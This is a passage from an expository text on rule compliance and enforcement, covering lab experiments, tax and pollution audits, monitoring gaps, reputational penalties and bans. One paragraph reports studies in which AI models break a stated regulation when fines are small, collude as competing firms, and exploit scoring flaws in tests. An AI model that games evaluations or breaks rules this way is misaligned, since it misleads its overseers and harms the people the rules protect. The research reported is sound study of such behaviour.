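These trials studied individuals, so their take-up rates and effects are weak evidence of how a company or government would respond. A pawnshop customer who signs a contract has to make the payments later. In a company, the managers who make a commitment may have left by the time it becomes burdensome, and their successors may never have agreed with it, which makes the problem closer to the Crown's than to the smoker's. Organizations also have lawyers and analysts who can calculate what a device will cost, so they may make fewer mistakes like the gym members'.

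Companies' penalties will probably also be too small, but for a different reason. John's savers seem to have chosen small penalties because they misjudged themselves. A company can choose a small penalty on purpose to get credit for a promise without giving up much, and outsiders can't easily tell if they don't know what it would gain by breaking the promise. Take-up is also a poor sign of need in both cases. Members who already planned to go to the gym could sign up safely. Similarly, the companies most willing to bind themselves may be those that never intended to do what the rule forbids.

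The trials also relied on outsiders. A bank held the savers' money, and smokers had to pass a urine test to show they had quit. Organizations, by contrast, often write their own rules, judge whether they have broken them and can amend them, as AI developers can with their own safety policies. None of these trials let participants do all three, so the results probably overstate how well promises would work under those conditions.

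Loan covenants are a closer match for organizations. A company that borrows from a bank often agrees to limits on its debts or dividends, and the bank can demand early repayment if the company exceeds them. The company can't waive these limits itself, and the bank has its own money at risk. But banks often waive a breach in return for a fee or a higher interest rate, so a covenant usually makes a breach expensive rather than impossible.

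## Laboratory experiments on costly rules and punishment

A saver who makes every deposit under a contract with a penalty may fear the penalty, or she might have saved without it. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell which, because penalties, reputation and concern for others usually occur together. Experimenters can remove all three, count how many people still follow a rule, and then add the motives back one at a time.

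### Waiting at a red light

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested whether people follow a costly rule. They had 14,034 participants, most of them American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the basic version, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. She starts with 20 units of money, worth $1, and loses one unit every second until she crosses the line. The light turns green after 12 seconds. She reads in the instructions that she will earn the most by finishing as fast as she can, and that the rule is to wait for the green light.

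Nobody punishes a participant for moving early, nobody else gains or loses, and the researchers don't know who she is. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, people who waited typically earned $0.35 and people who didn't earned $0.85, so breaking the rule earned them about $0.50 more.

Overall, 66 percent waited. The share was 70 percent among people who went straight to the task and 58 percent among those who first answered questions about how much they would earn by waiting or by moving early. Some people in the first group probably hadn't noticed that waiting would cost them money. In a later group of 501 people, all of whom answered the questions, 55 percent waited. People who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

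The habit of stopping at traffic lights doesn't explain this result. Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a cross above a grey area and told participants to wait until the cross disappeared. Sixty percent waited, the same share as among students who did the traffic light task in a laboratory in Nottingham. Other researchers told people in five countries to put balls into a blue bucket even though a yellow one paid more, and 56 percent followed that rule.

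### What other people do and think

A person alone at a screen may still care what others would do or think. Gächter and colleagues paid spectators to guess how many participants had waited, and the median guess was 60 percent, close to the actual share. When spectators were paid to guess what other spectators thought, about 90 percent rated moving early as socially inappropriate. So people expected others to follow the rule and to disapprove of breaking it, even though the rule served no purpose.

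To find out how many people wait because of these expectations, the researchers asked a new group to choose between waiting and moving early in five scenarios. These ranged from at most 20 percent of other participants following the rule to more than 80 percent. Each person's pay depended on their choice in the scenario that matched what had really happened, so they had a reason to take all five seriously. Another group made the same choices for different levels of disapproval.

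The share of people who chose to wait rose from 29 percent when hardly anyone else followed the rule to 56 percent when almost everyone did. Across these and later groups combined, 22 to 23 percent waited in every scenario. Gächter and colleagues treat them as people who respect the rule itself, and their share as a lower bound on respect for rules. Roughly another 30 percent waited only once enough others followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. About a third never waited when the scenarios described what others did, and the rest did not consistently shift toward waiting as the number of rule-followers rose.

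The overall compliance rate of 55 to 70 percent is therefore two or three times the share of people whose compliance didn't depend on others. Many of the people who complied might stop if they believed that most others had stopped.

Participants in another experiment repeated the task while watching circles that replayed the moves of one to six earlier participants. Among people who repeated the task alone, 77 percent waited. In groups of at least two, a single rule-breaker lowered the share who waited by about 8 percentage points, and when all six circles broke the rule, it fell to 55 percent. Watching others obey raised the share slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. The effect of watching rule-breakers partly persisted when people next did the task alone.

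### Adding a victim and a penalty

The last set of experiments added motives one by one. First, a breach canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Then the researchers added a 10 percent chance that a participant who broke the rule would lose all her earnings from the task, and finally they raised that chance to 90 percent.

| Consequence of moving early | Share who waited | Change from the row above, in points |
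|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | |
| The Red Cross loses $1 | 61% | +7 |
| The same, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 0 |
| The same, and a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | +16 |

The penalties worked much as Becker's model would predict. Someone who moved early gained 50 cents but risked losing 85 cents, so the expected penalty was 8.5 cents with a 10 percent chance of punishment and about 77 cents with a 90 percent chance. A person who cared only about average earnings would start to comply when the chance of punishment reached about 59 percent. Such a person would still move early at 10 percent, so the lack of any effect there doesn't show that people ignore small risks of punishment.

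Gächter and colleagues emphasize that the strong penalty added less than respect and expectations had already produced, but most people were already waiting, so the penalty could deter only the minority who were not. It stopped about two in five of the 38 percent who broke the rule under the weak penalty. The remaining 22 percent of participants still broke the rule, although on average they could expect to earn about 9 cents by moving early and 35 cents by waiting. Some may have been gambling, and about 6 percent of participants in a related experiment chose to break the rule whatever others did, perhaps out of defiance.

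### Fifty cents and an experimenter

The amounts of money were small. A gain of 50 cents equals about three minutes' pay at the study's average of $9.50 an hour. If many people would pay up to $1 to avoid breaking a rule, all of them would wait in this experiment, but none would if waiting cost $500. Because the researchers kept the price of waiting the same throughout, the results can't show how quickly compliance falls as the price rises. The results do suggest that compliance doesn't fade immediately with practice. Among people who answered the questions and did the task alone three times, the share who waited went from 50 percent to 63 percent and then 59 percent.

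Participants may also have waited to please the experimenter. The five scenarios varied what other participants did or thought, but the experimenter wanted people to wait in all of them, so waiting every time does not by itself show respect for the rule. Fear of punishment can produce the same pattern. When a breach had a 90 percent chance of being punished, 57 percent of people waited in every scenario, compared with about a quarter when a breach had no consequences.

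Gächter and colleagues accept that their participants were responding to the experimenter's demand, but reply that rules are demands, so this response is what they set out to study. That is a good answer for rules that come from an authority, such as traffic laws, but a weaker one for a treaty or a company policy, where the people who must follow the rule also wrote it and can change it.

Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, used deference to the experimenter to test Joseph Raz's idea that a rule is a reason to set other reasons aside. Their participants chose between two options, knowing what each would pay them but not what it would pay another person, which they could find out for free. The experimenter gave some participants no instruction, asked some to choose the option that was better for themselves, and asked others to choose the one that was worse for themselves.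 Most people followed the instruction either way, and they were less likely to check how their choice would affect the other person.

This fits Raz's account better than the economic one, under which a costly instruction should stop fewer people from looking than a profitable one. But Hoeft and colleagues point out that people may follow norms simply to avoid the trouble of deciding. Someone who follows an instruction without checking whether it hurts anyone may also follow a harmful one, so this kind of compliance isn't always desirable.

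In a 2021 attempt to repeat the traffic light experiment, only 25 percent of 381 people waited. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports that 60 percent of them had suspicious internet addresses and 40 percent said they had done a similar task before. Of those with experience, 15 percent waited, compared with 32 percent of the others. Gächter and colleagues are probably right to discount these data, since samples from two other recruitment platforms gave rates of 55 and 58 percent. Still, the low rate among experienced participants could mean that people learn that nothing happens to rule-breakers, or that people who sneak into the same study twice care less about rules.

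### Players who punish one another

In the traffic light task, a computer imposed the penalty at no cost to anyone else. In many groups, members have to punish one another, and a self-interested member would prefer to leave this to others. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000) tested whether people punish anyway.

Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, so a player loses 0.6 on each token she contributes, while the group receives 1.6. Each player earns 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all her tokens while the others contribute all of theirs earns 44. The game has the same structure as the one between the two fishing fleets, except that the instructions contain no rule,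 so a player who contributes nothing breaks at most an informal standard.

In one version, players then see what each of the others contributed and can spend tokens to punish them. Each punishment point reduces the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The first point a player gives to someone costs 1 token, and ten points cost 30. If three contributors each spend 1 token to punish a free rider who has earned 44, she is left with 30.8, less than the 32 she would have earned by contributing. But a self-interested player wouldn't punish anyone in the last round, because punishment could no longer improve anyone's later behavior. The reasoning that undermined cooperation between fleets with a known last season then implies that self-interested players will never punish or contribute.

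The 112 students in the experiment behaved very differently.

| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |

Punishment made the biggest difference in the last round. In groups that stayed together, 53 percent of players contributed nothing when they couldn't punish, and 82.5 percent contributed everything when they could. Contributions rose as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In the groups that stayed together, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

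A player in a group that stays together might punish a free rider in order to earn more in later rounds. In a 2002 follow-up, the same two economists ruled out this motive by ensuring that no two players met twice. Punishment could then benefit only the free rider's future group members, but 84 percent of participants still punished someone at least once. Their answers to questions about hypothetical free riders suggested that they punished out of anger.

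The punishers therefore seem to have acted on something other than self-interest, but the players who cooperated under threat of punishment may have been acting in their own interest. When experimenters later made a minority of players immune to punishment, those players learned to contribute less even though the others continued to cooperate. Many of the immune players still punished others for contributing too little. This suggests that much of the cooperation in these games results from deterrence.

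### Punishment of cooperators

Peer punishment works only if players aim it at free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Players punished free riders in every city, but in some, including Athens and Muscat, they also heavily punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to less than 6 in Athens.

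Punishing cooperators weakens deterrence, just as a coastguard's mistaken fines do. One likely motive is revenge. Free riders who were punished in one round couldn't tell who had done it, but they could guess it was the high contributors and punish them in the next. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance for things like tax evasion and fare dodging. The correlation covers only 16 groups of students and can't show which causes which. But it does suggest that peer punishment works least well where formal enforcement is also weak, which is where people would need it most.

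### Inspectors in the laboratory

Assigning punishment to an inspector avoids revenge between players. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Heiko Rauhut tested Tsebelis's prediction that harsher penalties reduce inspections rather than rule-breaking. He used a game in which participants could steal from one another and inspectors could pay to check on them. When the punishment was harsher, inspectors checked less, as predicted, but participants also stole less, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

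People in such experiments tend to respond to changes in their own payoffs, even when, in theory, only the other side should adjust. This is evidence against Tsebelis's prediction for inexperienced players, but weaker evidence about police forces and habitual offenders, who have years to learn how the other side behaves. Tsebelis himself expected offenses to fall at first.

In *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen compared fines with bonuses. In their game, the inspector receives the fine when she catches a breach and pays the bonus when she finds that someone has complied. Larger fines should reduce breaches, as in the earlier example of an inspector who keeps the fine.

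Bonuses for compliance should increase breaches, because they make inspections less profitable. If an inspector earns 10 from catching a skipper in the closed ground and pays 1 for each inspection, the equilibrium breach rate without a bonus is 10 percent. If she must also pay 2 to every skipper she finds complying, an inspection is worth 10*b* − 1 − 2(1 − *b*) to her, where *b* is the chance of a breach. This is zero when *b* is 0.25, so the bonus raises the breach rate to 25 percent.

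Nosenzo and colleagues found that fines reduced breaches, as predicted, but that bonuses did much less harm than the theory implies. This may be because people who expect a reward for complying want to return the favor, a motive the standard model leaves out. Together, these experiments support using fines, even where they should fail according to the equilibrium analysis.

### When control lowers effort

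An employer can sometimes avoid inspections by making a breach impossible. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this kind of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent has 120 points and decides how many to pass to a principal, who receives double that amount. Before the agent decides, the principal can require a minimum or leave the choice entirely to the agent.

| Minimum the principal could require | Average passed on without the requirement | Average passed on with it |
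|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 17 | 25 |

A required minimum of 5 points stopped selfish agents from passing on nothing, but it led many others to give less than they would have given freely. Every agent complied because he had no choice, yet the principal earned about half as much as she would have without the minimum, so compliance alone was a misleading measure of the rule's success. A minimum of 20 left the principal better off because it was high enough to make up for the lost goodwill.

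Many agents said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld's evidence supports this explanation, because agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum than when the principal chose it. Control by an outside authority may therefore do less damage than control by a partner.

Control hurts the principal less reliably than the original results suggest. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants in total. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the losses were usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained from the minimum.

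### AI agents under rules

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI agents. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier under a regulation that required certified vendors, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated the rule as a command, ten models complied every time. Adding that a breach carried a small and unlikely fine lowered compliance in seven models, from 100 to 34 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent in Gemma 4, perhaps because they treated the fine as a price, as parents may do when a day-care center fines them for late pickup. The smaller drops could be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 trials, and no model had to pay a fine. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, imposed fines on pairs of models that ran competing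 firms. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without a rule, 44 percent with a written ban, and 6 percent when a program fined or suspended firms for signs of collusion. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and it penalized some of the market patterns they used to measure collusion, so the models may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder. Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat on tasks. In tests that the AI security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.8 percent of cases, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, while iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates measure how often a model games a test, not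 how often it would break a clearly stated rule.

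## Field evidence on taxpayers and firms under inspection

In the traffic light experiment, people who waited gave up about 50 cents. Taxpayers and factories can gain far more by breaking a rule, and they usually hide it when they do. To find out how often they comply, researchers need a second measurement that the taxpayer or factory doesn't control, such as a thorough audit, a surprise visit or a satellite image.

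### Income that someone else reports

Suppose a worker pays 40 percent tax and could save 400 by hiding 1,000 of her income. The tax office audits one person in 100 and charges anyone it catches the missing tax plus an equal penalty, so hiding the income would cost her 8 on average. By Becker's condition, she and almost everyone else should hide income, but most people in rich countries report nearly all of theirs.

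Henrik Kleven, Martin Knudsen and colleagues studied why taxpayers comply in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Working with the Danish tax authority, they sampled more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly chose half for a thorough audit. The auditors found that people had left out only about 2 percent of their income. They had left out well under 1 percent of the income that an employer, a bank or another third party also reported to the authority, but about 40 percent of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment.

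Third parties report roughly 95 percent of Danish income. If an employer has reported a worker's wages to the tax authority, a computer can compare that figure with the one on her tax return, so her chance of being caught underreporting them is close to 100 percent even if audits are very rare. Becker's condition fits the Danish results when the calculation uses this probability instead of the audit rate.

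The following year, Kleven and colleagues sent letters to randomly chosen employees. Some letters announced that the authority would certainly audit the recipient, and others that it would audit half of the people who received them. Both kinds led people to report more of the income that nobody else reported for them, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. People whom the authority had audited the year before also reported more of this income. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed the reporting of wages and other income reported by third parties, where there was hardly anything to correct. Age, sex and similar characteristics predicted little about who evaded, compared with whether a person had income that nobody else reported.

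The researchers randomized the audits and the letters, but not the kind of income people had. People who want to evade tax may choose to work for themselves, so the gap in reporting between wages and self-employment income may partly reflect who earns each. Auditors also miss some cash payments, and if an employer and a worker agree on cash wages, neither reports the money. The near-perfect reporting of wages doesn't show whether wage earners are honest, because they have little opportunity to cheat.

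### Auditors who work for the plant

Danish employers usually have little to gain from lying about their workers' pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied third parties in the Indian state of Gujarat who had a strong reason to lie.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat, India, with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known for leniency gets more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly would have cost an auditor around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59 percent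 did.

The researchers put about half of 473 plants under a different audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

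Under the old system, in which plants employed their auditors, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system, which ended that arrangement, cut such readings by 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The new system therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

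The plants responded as well. About six months after the last audit visits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report. This is good evidence of deterrence, and the timing of the measurements suggests that the plants did not clean up only for the auditor's visit.

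Because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, the trial can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor, and if the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors can still win business by being lenient. Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain the result, because doing the work properly cost auditors an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit and the new system paid them only 21,000 more.

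The trial also ran for only two years, on money the researchers had raised. Under a permanent system, plants and auditors might find new ways to collude, or auditors might become more careful because they would have more future work to lose. The same conflict of interest arises in financial accounting and credit ratings, and in AI, where developers choose many of the outside evaluators who test their models.

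### Knowing which days count

The engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced, but the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of the days on which many of its air monitors will run. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used this calendar to study what happens on the other days.

Federal law limits the concentration of small particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and it may lose federal money for highways. Running a monitor every day is expensive, so many sites sample the air only every sixth day. Zou used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

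The air was 1.6 percent dirtier when the monitor was off, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7 percent in months after a county's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when recent readings had been far below it. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap around a site disappeared when the site closed.

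A small gap can matter to a county near the limit. Suppose the true average is 15.5 micrograms per cubic meter, the limit is 15, and the air is 7 percent dirtier on the five unmonitored days than on the monitored one. The monitor then records an average of about 14.6, and the county appears to comply. In the inspection game, committing to a fixed inspection rate deters the skipper only if he can't tell which nights the inspector will go out, because otherwise he can stay in port on just those nights.

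After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when the site would have taken readings and hardly changed on the others. Monitoring had therefore reduced pollution on one day in six without shifting it to the other five.

It is harder to tell who was responsible. A single factory usually has little influence on a county's readings and doesn't normally see last month's results, but local officials do see them. Zou examined public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Local agencies were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so someone must also have been cutting pollution in other ways. The gap doesn't measure how often rules were broken, since a city may legally issue a warning whenever it likes. The satellite measures the whole column of air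 at about 10:30 in the morning, so its 1.6 percent gap may not match the gap at ground level over a full day.

More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around sites that took a sample every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs of gaming at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor. By the agency's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling every sixth day and $41,000 with daily sampling, so switching all of the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily sampling would cost an extra $12 million a year. Random dates would be another solution, but the agency chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative costs of a random one.

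In September 2025, the agency's inspector general reported that the problem persists. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that nearly 36 percent of the intermittent sites had worse air when they were offline than sites that operated daily, and that the inspector general suggested polluters may be using the public schedule to time their peak emissions. Some sites run only once every 12 days, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams, which is less often than those Zou studied. The 36 percent figure does not measure the size of the gap, and some sites would have dirtier air on unmonitored days by chance. Zou's comparisons with daily and closed sites are therefore better evidence that the schedule causes the gap, while the inspector general's report shows that the agency still publishes the schedule.

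Someone who operates a pollution monitor can also turn it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors stopped working more often on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. They found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. Timing alone doesn't prove intent, because hot weather, for instance, might both raise pollution and make equipment fail.

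In an interview with Resources, an environmental policy magazine, Zou described a rule that removes the advantage of missing data. Under the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide from power plants, the agency replaces missing readings with the highest recent one if a plant's data have too many gaps. A plant therefore gains nothing by switching off its monitor when emissions are high. Zou reports that the plants' data are very complete.

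### More checks or harsher penalties

Gujarat's rules already included severe penalties. An auditor who filed false reports could lose his certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. These threats did little to prevent false reports while nobody checked the readings.

Research on crime also suggests that more checks work better than harsher penalties. In 1978, a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. His later *Deterrence* (Nagin 2013) reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently find that it deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, reaches a similar conclusion. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on a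 different 2013 essay by Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment."

Discounting may be part of the reason, because the extra years of a longer sentence come at the end. For someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, ten years in prison count as 6.5 years today and twenty as 8.8. Doubling the sentence therefore makes the punishment only 35 percent worse, or 3 percent worse with a discount factor of 0.7. Doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected penalty in both cases.

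This explanation doesn't apply to fines, which people pay soon after conviction. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers in Israel and the United States ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violence or property crime ran more red lights than others but responded just as strongly to a higher fine. Becker's model predicts that a higher fine reduces violations, though Tsebelis wouldn't expect the drop to last.

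The evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity comes mostly from long prison terms, and it doesn't show that the size of a company's fine is unimportant. The evidence on police doesn't measure deterrence alone. Extra officers also arrest some repeat offenders and break up fights before anyone gets hurt, which reduces crime even if no one is more afraid of punishment. Some researchers try to isolate deterrence by studying where the police patrol rather than how many people they arrest, but it is hard to separate completely from these other effects.

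### A fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that fining parents who picked up their children late from day care made lateness more common. The study covered ten private day-care centers in Haifa in 1998. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract set no penalty for lateness. The fine introduced in the study was much smaller than the 1,000 shekels an Israeli driver then faced for running a red light.

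After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They removed it at the start of week 17. The other four centers never had a fine. The table gives the average number of late pickups per center per week.

| Weeks | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
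| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups about doubled under the fine and didn't fall when it ended. Most parents still came on time, however. With about 34 children per center and five pickups a week, the share of pickups that were late rose from roughly 5 percent to 11 percent.

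Gneezy and Rustichini think the parents had feared something worse than a fine. Under a vague contract, a parent who was often late might expect the center to complain or even exclude the child. Once the center announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents concluded that this was the worst that could happen. On this account, the fine lowered the expected penalty, so the result is compatible with Becker's model. The account also explains why lateness stayed high after the center removed the fine, since parents had already learned that the center was lenient.

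Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and came to see the extra time as something they could buy. Half an hour of extra care cost about as much as a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Both this explanation and the first predict more lateness after a small fine, so the study can't distinguish between them. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped lateness entirely.

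The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the experiment had taken place as described. In remarks that Econlib quotes, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. His criticism is serious because every figure in the table depends on those records, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with changes that Rubinstein had suggested, and the managers agreed to let him call them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005) covers another ten centers, six of which introduced the same fine. Lateness rose again, and this time it was significantly higher after the fine ended than while it was in force. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before. These results answer part of the criticism, although the same two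 researchers ran both studies and each study had only six centers with a fine. Americans surveyed about a similar situation have said that a fine would make them more punctual, but such answers are weak evidence of what parents would actually do.

A small fine can backfire if people previously feared something worse or felt bound by an informal obligation. It is less likely to backfire where the old penalty was already clear, as it was for the Israeli drivers.

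### Losses beyond the fine

Day-care parents learned that a 10-shekel fine was the only penalty for being late, but a company that breaks the law may lose much more than its fine if investors and customers then refuse to deal with it on the same terms as before. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated this loss for all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for financial misreporting from 1978 to 2002.

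Fines and other legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value as news of the misconduct came out. Some of that loss was a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. The researchers subtracted this correction and the expected legal penalties from the total, and attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would demand better terms.

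| Part of the loss | Share of the total | For each $1 of false market value |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the share price | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Legal penalties | 8.8% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $2.71 |

The loss of reputation could add substantially to deterrence. Suppose a company that misreports keeps $1 of false value if nobody finds out, and otherwise loses that dollar and bears the penalties. If the only penalties are legal, misreporting pays on average whenever the chance of exposure is below about 74 percent. With the loss of reputation included, it pays only if the chance is below 25 percent.

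Nobody knows the real chance of getting caught, because the sample contains only companies that were. Karpoff and colleagues found about 40 percent as many enforcement actions as corrected accounts over the period. They treat this as a very rough guide, since some companies correct innocent mistakes and some guilty companies never correct their accounts.

The researchers estimated lost reputation by subtraction, so the estimate includes anything else that investors learned at the same time, for example that the managers were incompetent. It also measures the size of the penalty, not how many companies the penalty deterred. The penalty evidently failed to deter these 585, perhaps partly because shareholders bear the loss while managers decide what goes into the accounts. A manager who sells his shares before the truth comes out can gain from misreporting even if the company loses heavily.

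Polluters seem to escape this kind of penalty. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. They found that companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties would take from them, which left no significant loss from damaged reputation. First reports of an allegation lowered share prices by 1.69 percent on average, and the mean fine or damage award was $13.2 million, according to the investment firm Mirova's summary of the paper.

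Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this with the original data and then repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Although public concern about the environment had grown, share prices fell less than before, and the average loss of reputation was again insignificant.

The most likely explanation for the difference is who gets hurt. A company that deceives its investors has to raise money from the same people again, and they can charge more for it. Its customers and suppliers may also wonder whether it will keep promises that no contract covers. Karpoff and colleagues found that misreporting companies suffered larger losses of reputation when they depended more on such promises. But the people who breathe a factory's smoke often don't buy from it or lend to it, so they have no business to withdraw. In the models of repeated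 dealings, they would correspond to a third fleet that is harmed by the poaching but can't retaliate.

This comparison is observational, and the two kinds of misconduct differ in other ways. Misreporting makes investors doubt every figure the company has published, whereas they may learn little about its future profits from a chemical spill. A few companies with well-known brands could also have suffered real losses even if the average loss was insignificant. These studies measure what investors expect within days of the news, so they would miss a boycott that investors did not foresee.

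Still, the pattern suggests that reputation protects a company's business partners much better than it protects outsiders. Outsiders rely more on legal penalties, or on someone the company needs, such as a large customer that refuses to buy from polluters. If this is right, a carmaker that cheats on emissions tests should lose more than a factory that exceeds its permit by the same amount, because the carmaker also deceived its customers.

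## Compliance with trade sanctions and bans on goods

As more sellers obey a ban on a good, buyers have fewer places to buy it, so the price rises and the sellers who break the ban earn more. By contrast, a factory that exceeds its pollution limit saves roughly what it would have spent on cleaning up, however many other factories comply.

### A profit that grows with the penalty

Suppose a good costs traders 100 a crate to supply and sells for the same amount. The government then bans it, and anyone who still sells it has a 10 percent chance of paying a fine of 300 per crate. The expected penalty is 30 a crate, so a trader who cares only about average earnings won't sell for less than 130. If the price rises above that, more traders join in and competition brings it back down. The gain from breaking the ban, before any fine, is therefore 30 a crate, the same as the expected penalty.

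In Becker's model, a large enough fine keeps a skipper out of the closed ground because his gain from fishing there does not rise with the fine. Here, doubling the fine to 600 raises the price to 160, so selling is as attractive as before. The larger fine reduces trade only by driving away buyers. The ban is having an effect if buyers take 800 crates at 130 and 600 at 160, but if they still take 950 at 160, the government has mostly made the good more expensive.

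The ban also rewards traders who are good at avoiding detection. A trader with only a 5 percent chance of paying the fine of 300 has an expected penalty of 15 per crate. She can still sell each crate at 130, so she makes an average profit of 15 per crate.

### Drinking under Prohibition

The United States banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933. Drinking stayed legal, so the amount people drank shows what the ban achieved but not how many people broke it.

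Because there were no published sales figures for bootlegged alcohol, Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how these statistics had varied with alcohol sales when sales were legal, then used the figures from the 1920s to infer how much people were drinking. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. Consumption was almost the same just after repeal and returned to its pre-Prohibition level over the following decade.

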